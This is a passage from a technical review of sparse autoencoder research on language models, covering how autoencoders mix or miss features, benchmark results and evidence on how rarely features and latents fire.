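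One response is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which orders its latents and is trained to reconstruct the activations from the first few alone, from a larger group that includes them, and so on. If the first group contains a dog latent but no golden-retriever latent, the dog latent has to be active on golden-retriever activations too, or the first group will reconstruct those activations badly.

**A wrong active count.** Chanin and Garriga-Alonso devoted an earlier paper, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), to the claim that an incorrect L0 leads to incorrect features. A small calculation shows how. Take two features with perpendicular directions and a value of 1 when active, and an autoencoder with two latents that may use only one per input. If the latents match the features, the autoencoder misses one feature whenever both are active, for a squared error of 1. Now tilt the second latent by an angle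 θ towards the first feature. The error rises from 0 to sin²θ when only the second feature is active, but falls to 1 − sin 2θ when both are. If these two cases have probabilities q₁ and q₂, the best angle satisfies

tan 2θ = 2q₂/q₁

The best angle is above zero whenever the features sometimes occur together. For independent features with p = 0.01, it is only 0.6 degrees. If the second feature occurs in half of the cases where the first does, the best angle is about 32 degrees, and the tilt cuts the average error by 62%. The latent then mixes the two features and has a lower loss than the correct answer.

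If two latents can be active at once, latents that match the true feature directions reconstruct every input without error. But two latents spread wider apart than the true directions can also do this, by using both even when only one feature is active. The limit therefore has to be close to the true number of active features, which nobody knows for a language model and which presumably varies from token to token.

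### How sparse do the features have to be?

Cui and colleagues analysed this question in a simplified autoencoder with no biases or L1 penalty, whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder. They derived an optimal solution for feature directions arranged in antipodal pairs or polygons, as in the toy models, and found that it generally doesn't recover the true features. Full recovery is guaranteed only as S approaches 1, when almost every nonempty input has a single active feature.

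In one example from Cui and colleagues, three features share two dimensions, and the second and third point in opposite directions. True values of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 come out as 0.5, 0.2 and 0. They also call this shrinking, but it comes from interference between features rather than a penalty. In another example, the three directions form a triangle, and values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 come out as 0.3, 0 and 0.

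In the antipodal example, the layer loses information when it stores the features. The activation vector is (0.5, 0.2), exactly as it would be if the true values were 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so no method could tell the two cases apart from that vector. Describing these errors as limits of autoencoders is therefore somewhat misleading. The theorem also covers only fairly special geometries. Compressed sensing shows that other arrangements in many dimensions allow recovery with several features active, although this may require a better decoding method than a one-step encoder.

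Their proposed remedy gives less weight to reconstruction errors in dimensions that mix many features, using low variance as a sign of mixing. On artificial data with low sparsity, it recovered the true features more accurately. They also tested it on Pythia-160M, a small language model, using TopK autoencoders with k = 32. They had a language model describe each latent, then scored each description by how well it predicted which other texts activated the latent. Averaged over twelve layers, the score rose by 3.8 percentage points, with gains between 0.8 and 6.9. This is decent evidence that the latents became easier to describe, but it doesn't show that they came closer to the network's features.

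*SynthSAEBench*, the artificial benchmark introduced earlier, can directly test how well autoencoders recover features because its true features are known. Its 16,384 features share 768 dimensions, and their base activation probabilities range from 0.0005 to 0.4. About two thirds belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be active only when its more general parent is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of autoencoder on it, each with 4,096 latents, and varied the average number of active latents from 15 to 45.

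They treated each latent as a detector of its best-matching feature and scored it by F1, which combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent is active) with recall (how often the latent is active when the feature is present). Matryoshka autoencoders had the highest F1, about 0.88, even though they reconstructed the activations relatively poorly. Increasing the number of active latents improved recall but lowered precision. Stronger correlations between features improved reconstruction but slightly lowered F1, as one would expect if latents mix features that occur together.

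Linear probes trained with the true labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. A fixed linear readout could therefore extract nearly all of the information, so interference can't explain most of the gap. The benchmark also gives some support for using a simple encoder. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which pick latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction but detected features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these autoencoders got better at reconstruction but worse at recovering the features.

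The test's main weakness is that the autoencoders had only a quarter as many latents as there were features. A shortage of latents also makes mixing more likely, so the F1 of 0.88 doesn't isolate the effect of limiting the active count. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso respond that autoencoders for language models are always narrower than the true number of features, and that a good method should work despite this. That seems a reasonable target, though the true number is unknown. The benchmark's features are linear and mostly rare by construction, so violations of those assumptions can't explain the autoencoders' errors.

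By late 2026 the leading laboratories treated sparse autoencoders as one useful tool among several. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them "a valuable tool" in June and presented a new variant. But in December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that the company's team had shifted from its long-term programme to decompose networks into interpretable components towards research with nearer-term uses in safety. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

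## How rarely do features fire in trained models?

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can't directly count how often they are active. Instead, they usually count how often the latents of a sparse autoencoder are active. This evidence is partly circular because the autoencoder's training forces most latents to be inactive on any given token.

The average activation frequency also depends heavily on how many latents the researchers choose. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the same layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Each had fewer than 300 active latents per token on average. The average latent therefore fired on less than 0.03% of tokens in the autoencoder with about 1 million latents, and on less than 0.001% in the one with about 34 million.

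### How often concepts and tokens occur in text

Some frequencies can be measured without an autoencoder. The 0.13% figure for Arabic script comes from checking which characters appear in the text, but it is a single hand-picked example.

Token counts avoid this problem because they cover the whole vocabulary. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, counted a million tokens for each combination of four tokenizers and four text collections. In every case, a token's frequency was roughly inversely proportional to its rank, a pattern known as Zipf's law. If a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens followed this law exactly, the most common token would make up about 9% of text and the hundredth about 0.09%. Half of the tokens in the vocabulary would each appear fewer than 4 times per million, too rarely to measure well in a sample that size. A language model almost certainly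 represents which token it is reading, so these counts are decent evidence that it has many very rare features and a few common ones.

Liu and colleagues used these frequencies to study why wider language models have lower loss. They trained a ReLU toy model on features with activation probabilities proportional to 1/iᵅ, where i is the feature's rank. They controlled superposition with weight decay, which normally shrinks weights during training. With enough weight decay, the model represents only about as many features as it has dimensions, and its loss comes mainly from the features it leaves out. With negative weight decay, which pushes every feature direction towards length 1, it represents all the features and its loss comes from interference. Well-spread directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of about 1/m, so the loss falls roughly as 1/m.

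For a model with 50,000 features and α = 1, which is close to the value for tokens, doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions would reduce the loss by about 18% without superposition and by 50% with it.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated tokens as the features and studied the language model head, the final matrix that converts activations into a score for each possible next token. It has one row per token and far more rows than dimensions (m). No row had a length near zero, and the mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m. They fitted the models' loss as a constant plus a term that falls as a power of m, and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04.

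This is fairly good evidence that the head stores tokens in superposition, but weak evidence about how rare features are. In the toy model, the exponent stays near 1 for a wide range of frequency distributions. Changing the average number of active features changes the size of the loss but not the exponent. An exponent of 0.91 is therefore compatible with many different activation probabilities.

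The result is even weaker evidence about the inner layers, whose features are not simply tokens. Liu and colleagues did not analyse activations there. Processing in those layers also contributes to the loss, and wider models are usually deeper, so the fit cannot separate the effects of width and depth. The researchers suggest that both contributions to the loss may fall at a similar rate, but they do not know how the loss depends on depth.

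### How often latents fire

Bricken and colleagues found that latents in their small model typically fired on between one in a thousand and one in a million tokens. For one autoencoder, the histogram of firing frequencies had two main peaks, near 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. Almost all the latents in the more frequent group were interpretable, but almost none in the rarer group were. The researchers concluded that the rarer group was probably an artefact of training the autoencoder. Longer training made more of these latents stop firing altogether, which fits that explanation.

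Neel Nanda replicated the work on another one-layer model and reported, in a comment published with the paper, that more than half of his latents had frequencies below 1 in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare latents had almost the same encoder direction, and on one input 95% of them fired together. The direction reappeared when he trained with different random seeds, so he suspected that it reflected something real about the model, but he could not interpret it. Because these latents were far from independent, their low frequencies alone would be a misleading guide to how often they fire together.

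Bricken and colleagues also found that larger autoencoders had rarer latents. This was partly because one latent in a small autoencoder often corresponds to several more specific latents in a larger one. For example, one of their larger autoencoders had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. "The" is common, but a latent for "the" in mathematical text can be rare. It is unclear whether the network has one common feature here or a hundred rare ones. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the more specific latents are closer to the true features. If so, small autoencoders make features look more common than they are.

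*Literature Review*, an online summary of the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, reports that autoencoders with more latents found rarer and more specific concepts that smaller ones missed. A concept's frequency in the training data strongly predicted whether it had its own latent. The lowest frequencies researchers observe may therefore reflect the size of their autoencoder more than the rarity of the network's features.

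Many of the extra latents were dead, however, which Templeton and colleagues defined as not firing in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in the smallest autoencoder, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. Some of these may fire very rarely, since a latent with an independent one-in-10-million chance of firing on each token has a 37% chance of not firing in such a sample.

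Dead latents are much less common in some newer autoencoders. In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Only about 0.1% of the latents fired at frequencies below one in a million. The comparison with Claude 3 Sonnet is loose because that model's largest autoencoder had about 450 times as many latents.

### Latents that fire on many tokens

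Some latents are active far more often than the average. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. Their figures imply that roughly 100 of about 16,000 latents were dense in an autoencoder for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. These dense latents are about 0.6% of the total, but on average at least ten of them are active on each token.

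To test whether dense latents are training artefacts, Sun and colleagues trained an autoencoder on that layer and found the subspace spanned by its dense latents. They removed this subspace from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new one had very few dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents still appeared. They got the same results with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't remove dense latents either, and their number stabilised within about 100,000 steps.

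These tests are good evidence that dense latents depend on something specific in the network's activations, but they don't show that each latent matches a single dense feature. A group of sparse features in the same subspace could also produce a dense latent if at least one of them was usually active, and removing the subspace would remove that latent too. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some dense latents may be noisy mixtures of this kind.

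Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Latents can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two of them to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If the quantity is never zero, the feature is always active, even though each latent may be active on only half of the tokens. In the toy models, by contrast, a pair of opposite directions represented two separate features that were rarely active together.

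Sun and colleagues identified six kinds of signal among the dense latents:

| Kind of latent | What it appears to track | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or input | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in magnitude |
| Context-binding | An idea in the current text, which differs from text to text | Adding the direction shifts the model's writing towards that idea |
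| Nullspace | In some cases, how uncertain the model is about the next token | Removing the direction changes the entropy of the predictions |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes or suppresses share a first letter |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Word class predicts activation with an AUC of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance |
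| Principal-component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with that direction |

Several of these signals are dense because every token has a position in its sentence, and a large share of words are nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. Some of the same signals also appear in rarer latents. One alphabet latent for the letter R was active on 16% of tokens, while a more specific one for words beginning with "br" was active on 0.6%.

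The context-binding latents are the hardest to interpret, because they seem to have no fixed meaning. One pair in a middle layer appeared to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such directions and asked a second language model which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. For the eleven pairs with the best results, the second model found the answer unclear in 2 to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53 to 80% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues do not rule out that the directions represent general properties that are hard to describe.

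They explained fewer than half of the dense latents they found, so their evidence doesn't fully support their paper's title. Most of the analysis covers only one model, with a single autoencoder size and sparsity setting per layer.

Others regard dense latents as a failure of the method. A latent that is active on a third of all tokens is hard to describe from examples, and the purpose of a sparse autoencoder is to find latents that are both sparse and meaningful. In 2025, Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith of Google DeepMind tried to remove such latents by adding a penalty to the training loss. (Rajamanoharan is also a co-author of the paper by Sun and colleagues.)

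Penalizing dense latents could help where a dense latent is a mixture of sparse features. But if the network tracks something like position on every token, the penalty would force the autoencoder to either lose that information or spread it over latents that fire less often. Its latents would then look sparser even though the network hadn't changed. It therefore seems mistaken to treat density as a defect for the signals that Sun and colleagues identified.

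### Similar scores from nearly random directions

Researchers often defend an autoencoder's latents by citing good scores on standard tests. Korznikov and colleagues checked whether autoencoders need learned directions to get those scores. They trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with about 160 active latents per token, then compared them with versions in which some parts stayed random. In one version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

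That version explained 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for the fully trained one. On whether written descriptions of the latents predicted when they fired, it scored 0.88 and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Their scores were 0.66 and 0.72 for detecting a concept from a single latent, and 0.73 and 0.72 for editing facts. With completely fixed random directions, the score for detecting concepts was still 0.69, but the explained variance fell to 57%.

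Across all the models and layers tested, fully trained autoencoders still did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for detecting concepts and 20 of 30 for editing facts. The 0.8 limit is also looser than it might seem. A direction that meets it can still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to its starting point, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.02.

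All these versions had the same number of latents and the same target for how many should be active, so their average activation frequency was about 0.22% whether the directions were learned or random. A latent can fire rarely and be easy to describe without matching a rare feature of the network.

Bricken and colleagues had seen a related problem when they shuffled the weights of their small language model and trained an autoencoder on its activations. Many latents each fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Shuffling had destroyed what the model had learned, so how often these latents fired depended on how often their tokens appeared in the text.

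Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on their artificial dataset with widely varying activation probabilities. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent. The most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations in this dataset, which is partly why the autoencoders could still explain 71% of the variance. The median activation probability is about 4% for these frequent features and 0.045% for the whole dataset.

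An autoencoder can make features look too common by missing rare ones, or too rare by splitting common ones into many latents. Nobody knows which error is larger in a language model. A measured frequency is more trustworthy when researchers can check it against the text and show that the network uses the feature's direction, as Bricken and colleagues did for Arabic script.
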